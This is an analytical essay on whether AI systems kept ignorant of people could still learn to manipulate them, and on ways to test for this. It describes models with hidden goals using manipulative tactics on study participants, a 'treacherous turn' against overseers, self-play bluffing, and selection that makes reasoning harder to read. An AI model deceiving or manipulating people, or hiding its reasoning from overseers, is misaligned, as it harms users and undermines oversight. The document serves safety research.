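A model can learn a surprising amount about a subject from small traces of it in the training data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) notes that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from English documents that occasionally quoted a French phrase. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from data that a filter has approved.

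Still, a system seems unlikely to learn to exploit people from traces alone. GPT-2 learned French from scraps of French text, but a drawing of a saw contains no example of someone persuading an engineer to remove the guard. The traces would matter more to a system that had some other reason to work out what people are like.

### Designs that survive review

Developers who teach a system nothing about people still decide which of its designs to use. Suppose it produces 100 bridge designs, of which two are sound and 98 are flawed. Reviewers accept both sound designs and reject 93 of the flawed ones, but they miss the flaws in the other five and accept those too. Five of the seven accepted designs (71%) are flawed, even though the reviewers caught 95% of the bad designs and the system models nobody.

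The result depends on how rare sound designs are. If 40 of the 100 were sound and the reviewers still accepted 5% of the flawed ones, only about three of the 43 accepted designs would be flawed. Review is therefore least reliable when good answers are scarce, as they are for the hard problems people most want a powerful AI to solve.

One round of review doesn't teach the system anything, since the five flawed designs got through by luck. Repeated rounds of this outer-loop selection can change the system. If developers rework it whenever reviewers find a fault, they remove the kinds of fault reviewers can see and leave the others. A hidden fault will become more common if it brings an advantage. For example, leaving steel out of a joint that reviewers seldom check makes a bridge cheaper, so developers who like cheap designs may keep the versions of the system that do this. Those versions would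 produce faults that reviewers tend to miss, even though they contain no concept of a reviewer.

Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker than training on human judgement because it operates less often. A rough calculation supports them. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so choosing one version out of 100 conveys at most 6.6 bits (log₂ 100). Twenty such choices convey at most 133 bits, while a million thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings could convey up to a million. With a hundred or so bits, selection might fit a system to a few of its reviewers' habits, but could hardly teach it to win over a stranger. Automated selection, like the population-based training that Krueger and colleagues used, can run for many more rounds.

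Outer-loop selection is therefore a strong reason to distrust designs that merely look good, but it does little to make a system skilled at manipulation. Checks that don't rely on the reviewers' judgement help catch such designs. If a load test on a scale model caught four of the five flawed bridges, three designs would remain, and two of them would be sound.

### Forecasts that come true because people believe them

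A forecasting system can change what people do even if nothing in it represents people. Suppose one predicts petrol shortages from the levels in storage tanks. If nobody publishes a forecast, there is a 10% chance of a shortage in any week. But drivers who read a forecast fill up early, so publishing a probability *p* raises the chance to 0.1 + 0.88*p*.

The system first forecasts a 10% chance of a shortage each week, and shortages then occur in 18.8% of weeks. After its developers retrain it on the new data, it forecasts 18.8%, and shortages rise to 26.5%. With repeated retraining, the forecast settles at 83%, which matches the actual rate of shortages.

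In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) call a prediction "performatively stable" if it is the best fit to the outcomes it helps bring about. They prove that repeated retraining settles on such a prediction as long as outcomes don't respond too strongly to predictions. In the petrol example, the drivers add 0.88 points of risk for each point of forecast, which is below the limit of one.

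A stable forecast need not be the most accurate one available. Its error can be measured as the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with a shortage counted as 1 and no shortage as 0. The 83% forecast has an error of 0.14. A forecast of 100% would cause shortages in 98% of weeks and have an error of only 0.02. Developers who tried out many versions and kept the most accurate would therefore choose one that sets off panic buying nearly every week. Drivers would have little reason to distrust it, because it would nearly always be right.

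In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), characters argue over whether a machine built only to make accurate predictions would start manipulating the world to make those predictions come true.

A system like the petrol forecaster can do real harm with very little intelligence, but it isn't fully cut off from people. The tank levels it trains on reflect what drivers did after reading its forecasts. Developers can prevent this feedback by training it only on weeks when nobody saw the forecast. The forecaster has learned only how drivers respond to one kind of message, and couldn't use that to get anything else from them.

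### Bluffs and altered photographs

Deception can also arise from the structure of a task. Pluribus, a six-player poker program, learned to bluff by playing against copies of itself, without any records of human games. Its developers, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, report in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019) that it beat elite professionals over 10,000 hands.

A simple case shows why self-play leads to bluffing. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips and the program can make a final bet of another 100. If it bets only on strong hands, its copies learn to fold whenever it bets. A bluff then wins the pot every time, so training reinforces bluffing. As bluffs become more common, the copies learn to call them. A player who calls risks 100 chips to win 200, so calling breaks even when a third of the bets are bluffs. The program's share of bluffs therefore tends toward a third.

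This kind of bluff works on any opponent who can't see the cards, even a perfect player, so it doesn't exploit a specifically human weakness. Pluribus also did not adapt its strategy to the habits of the people it faced. Its bluffing shows that a system can learn to mislead without human data if its training includes hidden information and opponents with conflicting interests. A system that learned to negotiate against copies of itself might mislead people in the same way, but it would get no practice exploiting loneliness or deference to experts unless its copies happened to have similar weaknesses.

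Altered photographs come closer to exploiting something about people. Computer-vision researchers can change a picture so slightly that it looks the same to a person, yet a neural network gives it the wrong label with high confidence. They do this by repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise the network's probability for the wrong label. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such changes also affect people.

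Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, describe an experiment in which people saw two altered versions of the same photograph, for instance one pushed toward "cat" and the other toward "truck", and were asked, with no time limit, which looked more like a cat. Even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 on a scale from 0 to 255, people chose the version pushed toward the category they were asked about 52% of the time. A neural network that had played no part in making the changes chose that version 85.3% of the time. Participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily.

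A shift from 50% to 52% would rarely matter to one person, but among a million people it would give one option a lead of 40,000. However, the experiment forced people to choose between two nearly identical pictures. When people had to say what an altered picture showed, they made few mistakes. Veerabadran and colleagues leave open whether such changes could, for example, make a politician look more trustworthy.

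An earlier study, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, provides some contrary evidence. It found that people agreed only weakly with networks about other images designed to fool the networks, and that this agreement fell almost to chance under tighter controls. Much of the agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on features such as colour. Such guesses are less likely to explain the later result, because the image changes in that study were much subtler and people's choices between the same two pictures depended on the question they were asked.

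The networks had also learned from human data, in the form of photographs that people took and labelled. They learned from the labels how people sort the world into categories such as cats, trucks and vases, and even the choice of what to photograph reflects human interests. Veerabadran and colleagues think the changes affect people because human and machine vision are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. If so, a network trained on unlabelled pictures from a robot's camera might discover some of the same effects, but they didn't test one.

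### What filtering training data achieves

Experiments that remove one subject from a language model's training data give an idea of how well a model can be kept ignorant of it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to create models that lacked knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable values) from scratch. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, or about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training.

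The filtered models did no better than chance on specialised biology questions when they couldn't compare the possible answers, and they did as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. They also withstood further training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of text that had been filtered out. Models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training withstood less than a tenth as much.

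Rathi and Radford removed medical content from training data token by token instead of dropping whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was no better at predicting medical text than an ordinary model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Yet the filtered models could still distinguish medical text from other text almost as well as an ordinary model, which made it easier to train them to decline medical questions. Perhaps developers could likewise train a system kept away from human data to avoid the subject of people, even though it knew very little about them.

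It can be fairly easy to teach a model what was kept out of its training data. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical documents and also interrupted training at regular intervals to make the model slightly worse at predicting some of them. Their largest model, with about a billion parameters, then had to train on 2.09 million tokens of medical text to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is about twenty times as much, but still only about one ten-thousandth of the text in the model's original training. These figures aren't comparable with those from *Deep Ignorance*, which tested whether models could answer questions.

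Knowledge of people would be much harder to filter out than knowledge of medicine. Glarou and Jaggi could discard the most medical fifth of their text and still have plenty left, but novels, emails, court records and restaurant reviews all reveal how people think. Even software manuals do, because their writers anticipate what readers will get wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that filtering costs money and makes mistakes even when the target is narrow.

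Filtering also works better on some capabilities than others. According to Casper and colleagues, removing whole fields of science or engineering can have a lasting effect, but removing examples of simpler tendencies, such as toxic language, does not. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is because a model can be toxic without any precise knowledge, while virology depends on facts found in a small share of documents. Flattery and false urgency seem more like toxic language, so developers who want a human-blind system would probably have to do without ordinary text. *Thoughts on Human Models* suggests training in virtual environments that a program generates, which should be much less likely to produce models of humans than training on people's writing and videos.

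### Meeting people for the first time

A system that starts out ignorant may still gain knowledge later. O'Brien and colleagues gave their models 1,000 biology questions, each with a passage that contained the answer. The models trained on filtered data did well, although they had never learned the facts in training. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore warns against relying on filtering alone, because it doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that a search tool or a user supplies later.

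A human-blind system could receive information about people in the same way. If an engineer asks it for a quicker solution because his manager is losing patience, he has told it that he has a manager who can be displeased and that he wants to avoid this. But the filtered models could make sense of an unfamiliar passage because they understood English and a good deal of ordinary biology, whereas a system with no concept of a person might not know what to do with the engineer's remark. Finding an answer in a passage is also much easier than using a few facts about someone to manipulate him.

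A powerful general reasoner might overcome these difficulties. If a system can work out how an unfamiliar machine behaves by observing it, forming hypotheses and testing them, it can try the same methods on people. If developers removed a component that models people, the system might use its general learning ability to rebuild it. Developers could not easily prevent this without also making the system worse at learning about other unfamiliar things.

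In his 2021 conversation with Garrabrant, Shah accepted that a science system somewhat smarter than people would probably be safer if it knew nothing about them. He was much more worried about systems far beyond that level. These might seek more resources, which would give them a reason to study the outside world and the people in it. They could then learn about people quickly and carry out a "treacherous turn", in which they behave well until they can act against their overseers.

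The system might not need to know that its overseers were human. A participant in the discussion suggested that a system that understood agents in general could attack whoever was running it. Garrabrant agreed that reasoning about agents in general was dangerous, though less so than reasoning about people. He was unsure whether a system could achieve anything very powerful without reasoning about agents.

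Learning to exploit people through contact with them is the most serious threat to human-blindness in a very capable system, but the evidence is mostly argument. The system would need goals that people could help or obstruct, enough contact with people to learn from, and the ability to learn before anyone notices. A system that deliberately worked out a theory of people might also be able to state it, and its manipulation would then no longer show skill without psychology.

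### Oversight that teaches a system about its overseers

Watching how a system reasons and correcting it when it starts to think about people is an obvious precaution, but one that itself brings in information about people, as Garrabrant pointed out in the same conversation. Unlike the validity of a proof, feedback on reasoning depends on what the overseer finds clear, suspicious or acceptable. Shah guessed that oversight might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, a number he admitted he had made up, but add only 1% to a system for sales or marketing, which would be full of such information anyway.

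Shah hadn't appreciated this drawback before the conversation, which left him a little more interested in human-blind systems. But he still thought that what a system learns about people depends mainly on its task, and that an approach with close oversight was far more likely to succeed. If developers don't give feedback on a system's reasoning, it may reach good results by a process that nobody understands or would approve of.

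Garrabrant accepted that this was a real danger. When he said that modelling people is close to manipulating them, he mainly meant that an overseer would struggle to tell the two apart, not that a system would suddenly switch from one to the other. He thought the two approaches carried different kinds of danger, wasn't confident about which danger was greater, and wanted researchers to work on both because neither satisfied him.

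Developers could inspect a system's reasoning without using what they find to train it, which would keep their judgements out of the reward. But if they saw the system reasoning about people, they would have to abandon or change it. Each time they changed it and looked again, they would be selecting for versions whose reasoning looked acceptable, including any whose reasoning had only become harder to read.

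## Can questioning a system show that it is blind to people?

Developers who kept human data away from a system would want to check that they had succeeded. A verbal test is the easiest check. An examiner might ask it whether people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, what makes people hurry, or where Jill will look for her toy. If it can't answer, the examiner concludes that it has no model of people and therefore can't manipulate them.

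A system with no model of people couldn't reliably manipulate new people, though it might mislead someone by luck, or because its developers had kept the versions whose faults they missed. But failing a quiz about psychology doesn't show that a system has no such model. Dezfouli and colleagues' steering networks would have failed any quiz, because they couldn't produce a sentence, yet they had learned enough about people to steer them.

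### What a failed quiz is worth

A failed quiz can be weak evidence that a system has no model of humans, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that, before any testing, a system has a 30% chance of having a usable tacit model of humans. Systems with no model fail the quiz 95% of the time and pass by luck the other 5%. Systems with only a tacit model fail it 80% of the time. The examiner then runs a steering test, which finds no steering in 95% of systems without a model and 10% of systems with one. The table applies these rates to 1,000 systems.

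| | No usable model | Tacit model only |
|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 700 | 300 |
| Fail the quiz | 665 | 240 |
| Fail the quiz and show no steering | 632 | 24 |

Of the 905 systems that fail the quiz, 240 have a tacit model, so failing it lowers the chance that a system has one only from 30% to about 27%. Of the 656 that also show no steering, 24 have a tacit model, or about 4%. The steering test alone would also have lowered the chance to about 4%.

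The result depends mainly on the 80%. The sceptic thinks a system that can manipulate a wary person could also report what it knew about that person, and so might use 10% instead. A failed quiz would then be exactly as informative as the steering test. But animals that deceive, shoppers who misidentify what influenced them, and networks without language all suggest that skill often comes without the ability to explain it.

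Passing the quiz is more informative than failing it. In the example, a pass raises the chance that the system has a model from 30% to 63%. In practice, an examiner who gets a good explanation of loss aversion can stop testing, because the system plainly isn't human-blind. Verbal tests can therefore catch failed attempts at blinding, such as a filter that let psychology textbooks through, but they can't certify that a system is blind.

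Indirect questions can catch more of these failures. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes models that had to infer a user's gender during training to answer questions coherently. The researchers checked whether the models had done so with 400 questions that each had two possible answers. One asked which range the user's recommended daily iron intake fell into, given the user's age and whether the user had monthly bleeding. A model can choose the right range without saying that the user is a woman. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) found that two models, OLMo and Gemma, sometimes didn't mention a user's age even though their answers showed that they had retained it. Questions like these test whether a system uses information about a person, so they are closer to a steering test, but the examiner still has to guess what the system might know.

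A system can also pass a quiz without having the skill. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but often made mistakes when recognising, producing or editing examples. Newer models may do better, but the experiments of Moore and colleagues and of Slater and colleagues also suggest that a model's answers about people's minds are a poor guide to how successfully it changes them.

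### Testing whether real people change their minds

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, is a steering test of a recent model, Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 people in nine experiments.

In the financial experiments, participants believed they were trying out an investment platform. They divided an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between a steady fund and a risky one, discussed the choice with the model for at least five exchanges, and then divided the money again. The model had a hidden instruction to promote one of the funds. For some participants, it also had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. For others, it had only the hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive. A control group read cards with arguments slanted toward one fund instead of talking to the model. The experiments on public policy and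 health supplements worked much the same way.

The table gives the percentage of people who crossed over to the promoted option, among those who had leaned the other way at first.

| Subject | Cards only | Model with a hidden goal | Model with a hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The results would be hard to interpret without the control group, in which between a third and a half of people changed sides after reading a few one-sided cards that couldn't adapt to the reader. Talking to the model nearly doubled that rate in finance, but in health the model with only a hidden goal did no better than the cards.

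The researchers also gave participants a chance to act on their views. In the financial experiments, people could keep a small bonus or stake it on the strategy they had just chosen. About 62% staked it after talking to the model with tactics and 60% after talking to it without them, compared with 52% after reading the cards. The model had no statistically significant effect on spending in the other two topics, where people could donate to a non-profit or pay for a trial of the supplement.

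Counting manipulative tactics in transcripts, instead of questioning the model, may not show how much it influences people. In the policy conversations, the model used at least one of eight tactics in 30.3% of its replies when told to and 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal, but the extra tactics made no significant difference to how many people changed sides. People were less likely to move toward the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it disparaged some group or cast doubt on sources such as the news.

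Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, found a similar gap. They had 1,035 people in the US and UK discuss everyday questions, such as whether to start investing, with GPT-4o. In some conversations the model had a hidden aim that was either harmful to the user, such as encouraging risky investments, or good for them. People rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers applied four published methods for detecting manipulation or judging the quality of persuasion from a transcript. The scores did not correlate with how far people's beliefs had moved.

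Steering tests have their own weakness because they also count honest persuasion. If someone moves money to a steady fund after hearing a good argument, the test counts that as a success for the model. A positive result therefore shows that a system can steer people, but the tester must still find out how it did so. This matters for a system that is supposed to be human-blind, because a correct proof or a sound engineering argument ought to change people's minds.

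The experiments also differ from ordinary life. The researchers invented the funds, supplements and non-profits, stopped people leaving the browser window in the policy experiments so that nobody could look up the non-profits, and could not ethically cause real harm. King (2026), announcing the study for Google DeepMind, called the materials the "first empirically validated toolkit" for measuring this kind of manipulation in the real world, but the study's own claims are more cautious.

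### Substituting simulated people

Testing manipulation on simulated people costs less than testing it on real ones, and nobody gets hurt if the manipulation works. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, the researchers also had a language model play the participants, using descriptions of people who knew much or little about the subject and who tended to accept or resist advice. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics in 64.5% of its replies to these simulated people when told to, and in 22.3% when it had only a hidden goal. Both figures are more than twice those for real participants. The researchers attribute the difference to how simulated and real people behave in conversation.

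These conversations measured only what the model wrote. A full steering test with simulated people would also require them to change their minds when real people would. Shen and colleagues asked language models to predict how much each real participant's belief had changed. The predictions correlated with the actual changes at about 0.3 to 0.5, so they accounted for roughly 9 to 25% of the variation. Some models also consistently overestimated or underestimated the change.

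A test will overstate how dangerous a system is if the simulated people give in too easily, and understate it if they are too stubborn. For example, a tester who had used only Moore and colleagues' perfectly rational program would have missed o3's success with people.

Simulated people are therefore better for finding problems than for ruling them out. Testers could run thousands of simulated conversations, pick the approaches that worked, and try those on fewer real people. If nothing worked in the simulations, they would still need to test the system with real people.

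### What a negative steering test leaves open

A finding of no steering applies only to the people tested, and the test could have missed a small effect. By the formula for comparing a shop's two messages, a test with 1,000 people in each of two groups can reliably detect a difference of about 6 percentage points if about half of people would choose the option anyway. Detecting a difference of 2 points would take 10,000 people in each group.

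An average effect of 2 points could hide serious harm to a few people. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to single out gullible users who made up only 2% of the total. A system that swayed all such people and nobody else would raise the average by at most 2 points, and a test with 1,000 people in each group would probably fail to detect it. Testers could look for vulnerable people, but they would have to know which weakness to look for and justify exposing those people to the system.

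In the Google DeepMind study, a test in one country was also a poor guide to another. Of 24 comparisons between participants in India and those in the UK or US, 22 showed significant differences in how often people changed their views or acted on them. Success in finance didn't predict success in health either, although the slanted cards worked unusually well in health, which left the model less room to improve on them.

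A negative result also applies only to the channel tested. A system that designs bridges may be unable to hold a conversation, so its developers would learn nothing from testing it by chat. They would have to test it through the outputs it will produce in use. For example, they could mix its flawed designs with equally flawed designs from another source, ask engineers to review them all, and see whether the engineers approved the system's designs more often. That test still wouldn't cover what the system could do by choosing when to submit a design or which of several to put first.

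Practice may matter most of all. Dezfouli and colleagues' steering networks, for example, would not have steered anyone before training. A test on the day of release doesn't measure any skill the system later learns from users who reward it.

To find out what a system could learn, testers would have to let it practise on people and reward it for success, which would give it the knowledge its developers are trying to keep from it. Testing a copy and deleting it afterwards would avoid this. But even if the copy learned nothing useful in 1,000 attempts, the original might still learn something in a million, or from people who were easier to influence.

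These limits affect the probability example, which uses a 10% chance that a system with a tacit model shows no steering. That figure assumes a test with suitable people, the right channel and enough practice. Suppose the testers chose the wrong channel, and 70% of systems with a tacit model showed no steering. The chance that a system has such a model after a failed quiz and a negative steering test would then be about 21%, not 4%.

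### Looking for people inside the network

An investigator can also look for information about people in a system's internal activity. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a fact, such as a user's age group, from the numbers inside a network. If the predictions are accurate, the numbers contain information about that fact, even if the system never mentions it.

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) used probes on a version of Llama 2, an early open chatbot. They had language models write 13,900 conversations in which the user had a particular age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. After each conversation, they added the start of a sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained probes on the chatbot's activity at that point. The best probes correctly identified the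 user's group 94 to 98% of the time.

The researchers then tested whether this kind of information affected the chatbot's answers. While it was answering a question, they pushed its activity in the direction associated with one group or another, using a second set of probes trained on the end of the user's last message. For each trait, GPT-4 compared pairs of answers to 30 questions and matched 93 to 100% of the pairs to the intended groups. When someone asked how to travel to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers pushed its activity toward low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights.

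In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a classifier on short sequences from the text of the conversations, without using the chatbot's activity. It identified the traits 92 to 98% of the time, and the accuracy of every probe that Chen and colleagues had used to read the traits fell within its margin of error. The imaginary users' wording revealed their traits, so a probe could score well just by picking up that wording. Garg concludes that the probes' scores don't show whether the chatbot had a model of its users.

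Garg proposes judging a probe by how much of the gap it closes between the "floor", which is the accuracy an investigator can get from simple features of the input, and perfect accuracy. If the text alone gives 90%, a probe that scores 95% closes half the gap. If the text alone gives 50%, the same score closes nine-tenths of the gap and is much better evidence.

This criticism doesn't undermine the Hawaii result, because Garg's method doesn't test whether a model uses the information that a probe finds. Chen and colleagues did change how the chatbot treated users by changing its internal activity. But a strong artificial change may produce a state that never arises in conversation, so the experiment is weaker evidence that the chatbot normally forms such judgements of its users.

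Investigators can design better probes by training them in one setting and testing them in another, where the same wording no longer helps. Garg reports that, in research on whether language models represent truth, probes that other researchers had trained on statements comparing numbers were 97% accurate on statements about Spanish translations, while a text classifier did no better than chance. To look for a model of impatience, an investigator could train a probe on people who send curt messages and test it on people who show impatience in other ways.

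Probes might reveal more about users than a model can state. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) asked Kimi K2.6, a recent reasoning model, to infer users' traits from their conversations. Kimi did better than always guessing the most common group for gender and English proficiency, but not for age, education or marital status. Probes on two other models, Gemma and Llama, did better than such guessing in some later layers for nearly every trait. The comparison isn't fair, because the models differed and the probes had labelled examples to learn from. A fairer test would question and probe the same model.

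Probes also work on systems without language. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) used them on agents trained by reinforcement learning to cook with a partner in a simplified version of *Overcooked*. The probes tested whether an agent's memory contained information about how fast or competent its partner was. For comparison, the researchers trained agents with no memory, agents that had only ever met one partner, and agents that couldn't influence their partners. An investigator could use the same design with human partners to look for a tacit model of people.

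A probe's main weakness is that someone has to decide what to look for. A probe for age and gender would miss a network's information about how long people keep pressing a button after a loss. Investigators who can give the system goals could instead infer its model from its choices, as Richens and colleagues did. But they too would have to choose which human responses to investigate. Even a probe that finds a detailed model of users can't show whether the system uses it to help or exploit them, a distinction Garrabrant thought nobody could make from the inside.

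### Checking what a system had the chance to learn

Developers can also keep records of everything that could have taught a system about people. The records would cover its training data, every source of reward, each time someone compared versions and kept one, and whatever users told it after release. An auditor could then check whether the system had an incentive to influence people, in Carroll and colleagues' sense.

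Such records can reveal a danger before anyone tests for it. For example, an auditor who saw that the GPT-4o update rewarded the model for users' ratings could have asked for a test for flattery before launch.

Even before any testing, clean records lower the estimated chance that a system has a tacit model. If they justified a starting estimate of 5% instead of 30%, a negative steering test would lower it to about 0.6%. No quiz could lower the estimate that much under the example's assumptions, because nearly all systems fail the quiz.

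However, records show only what went into a system, so an auditor couldn't use them to tell what it had inferred about people from drawings of machines. Records of filtering are also only as reliable as the filter. If a filter caught 99.9% of 100 million documents about people, 100,000 would still get through.

A system may also contain parts made elsewhere, such as an image network trained on photographs with human labels or a reward model that learned from human ratings. Even if the system's developers kept perfect records of their own work, they might not know what those parts had learned.

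### Watching for changes in the people affected

The remaining option is to monitor people for signs that something has steered them, which requires no access to the system and no theory of what it has learned. George and colleagues propose a way to do this in "Attractor Inversion", which appears on the website of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They studied the effects of steering in a two-button game and a game with go and no-go signals, the same kinds of task that Dezfouli and colleagues used.

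They fitted small recurrent networks to people's choices. Each network had only four internal units, so they could analyse how its preferences changed from trial to trial. They looked for fixed points, the levels at which a preference would settle if the same thing kept happening. For instance, if a player pressed one button again and again without winning, her preference would shift a little after each loss and eventually stop shifting.

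For one button, this level was −0.24 in ordinary play and +1.11 under steering. If the scale is log-odds, where 0 means indifference, the chance of choosing one particular button rose from about 44% to 75%. George and colleagues report in a second account of the work that the levels after wins did not change significantly. The difference under steering was therefore in how people responded to losing. That may be because a steering network rewards its target only some of the time, so players learn to carry on after a loss. In the other game, the level for no-go signals also changed sign, from −2.81 to +1.32.

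The researchers propose fitting such a network to each user's records on a real platform, then flagging anyone whose fixed point after losses falls outside the normal range. They found that people's fixed points in ordinary play predicted how strongly steering would affect them, with a correlation of −0.60. A platform could use this to protect the people most at risk or to find and exploit them, so the measurements would also need protection.

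George and colleagues call their method deployable, but they report results only from these two narrow tasks, not from deployment. A player in the two-button game makes the same simple choice 100 times, whereas someone using a video app faces different clips every night, and it isn't obvious what would count as a loss. The method also needs a record of normal behaviour, which may not exist on a platform where an algorithm has shaped people's choices from the start.

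An unusual fixed point wouldn't prove that anyone had been steered either. People might change how they respond to disappointment because a shop improved its products or because they lost their jobs. Suppose a system steers 1% of a platform's million users, and the monitor flags 90% of those users and 5% of the rest. The monitor would flag 9,000 people correctly and 49,500 by mistake, so only about 15% of the flags would be right.

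The same monitor would work better on groups than on individuals. If the platform kept some randomly chosen users away from the system, the monitor would flag 5% of them and 5.85% of the others. With hundreds of thousands of people in each group, chance could hardly explain that difference. The platform would know that the system was changing people, even if it couldn't tell which ones.

However, monitoring can only detect steering that has already begun, and it needs a series of choices to analyze. It could reveal that a feed had slowly worn down someone's resistance to betting clips, but it would be useless against a single successful request to the engineer on the night shift.

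### An experiment that could settle more

No published experiment appears to have removed psychology from a model's training and then tested whether the model could steer people. Dezfouli and colleagues' networks could not answer a quiz because they had no language, and the filtering experiments on biology and medicine tested knowledge rather than the ability to steer people.

A direct experiment would train two language models from scratch, one on ordinary text and one on text with as little about people as possible. The second might learn language from machine manuals, proofs, programs and computer-generated stories about objects. Both models would then practise the same task, receiving a reward whenever a person chose a target option. At several points, perhaps before practice and after 100 and 10,000 attempts, the researchers would measure each model's success with new people and quiz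 it on human psychology. They could start with simulated people that had a few invented weaknesses, then move to real people and small stakes.

The ordinary model would probably be ahead at first, because it would already know many ways to persuade. If the filtered model caught up while still failing the quiz, it would have learned to steer people without being able to state any psychology. The researchers could then change the goal and the people to see how far the skill carried over. If the filtered model never caught up, explicit psychology would look much more important than the small games suggest. If it began to pass the quiz as it got better at steering people, the sceptic's figure of 10% would be more realistic than 80%, and failing the quiz would be much stronger evidence that a system is blind to people.
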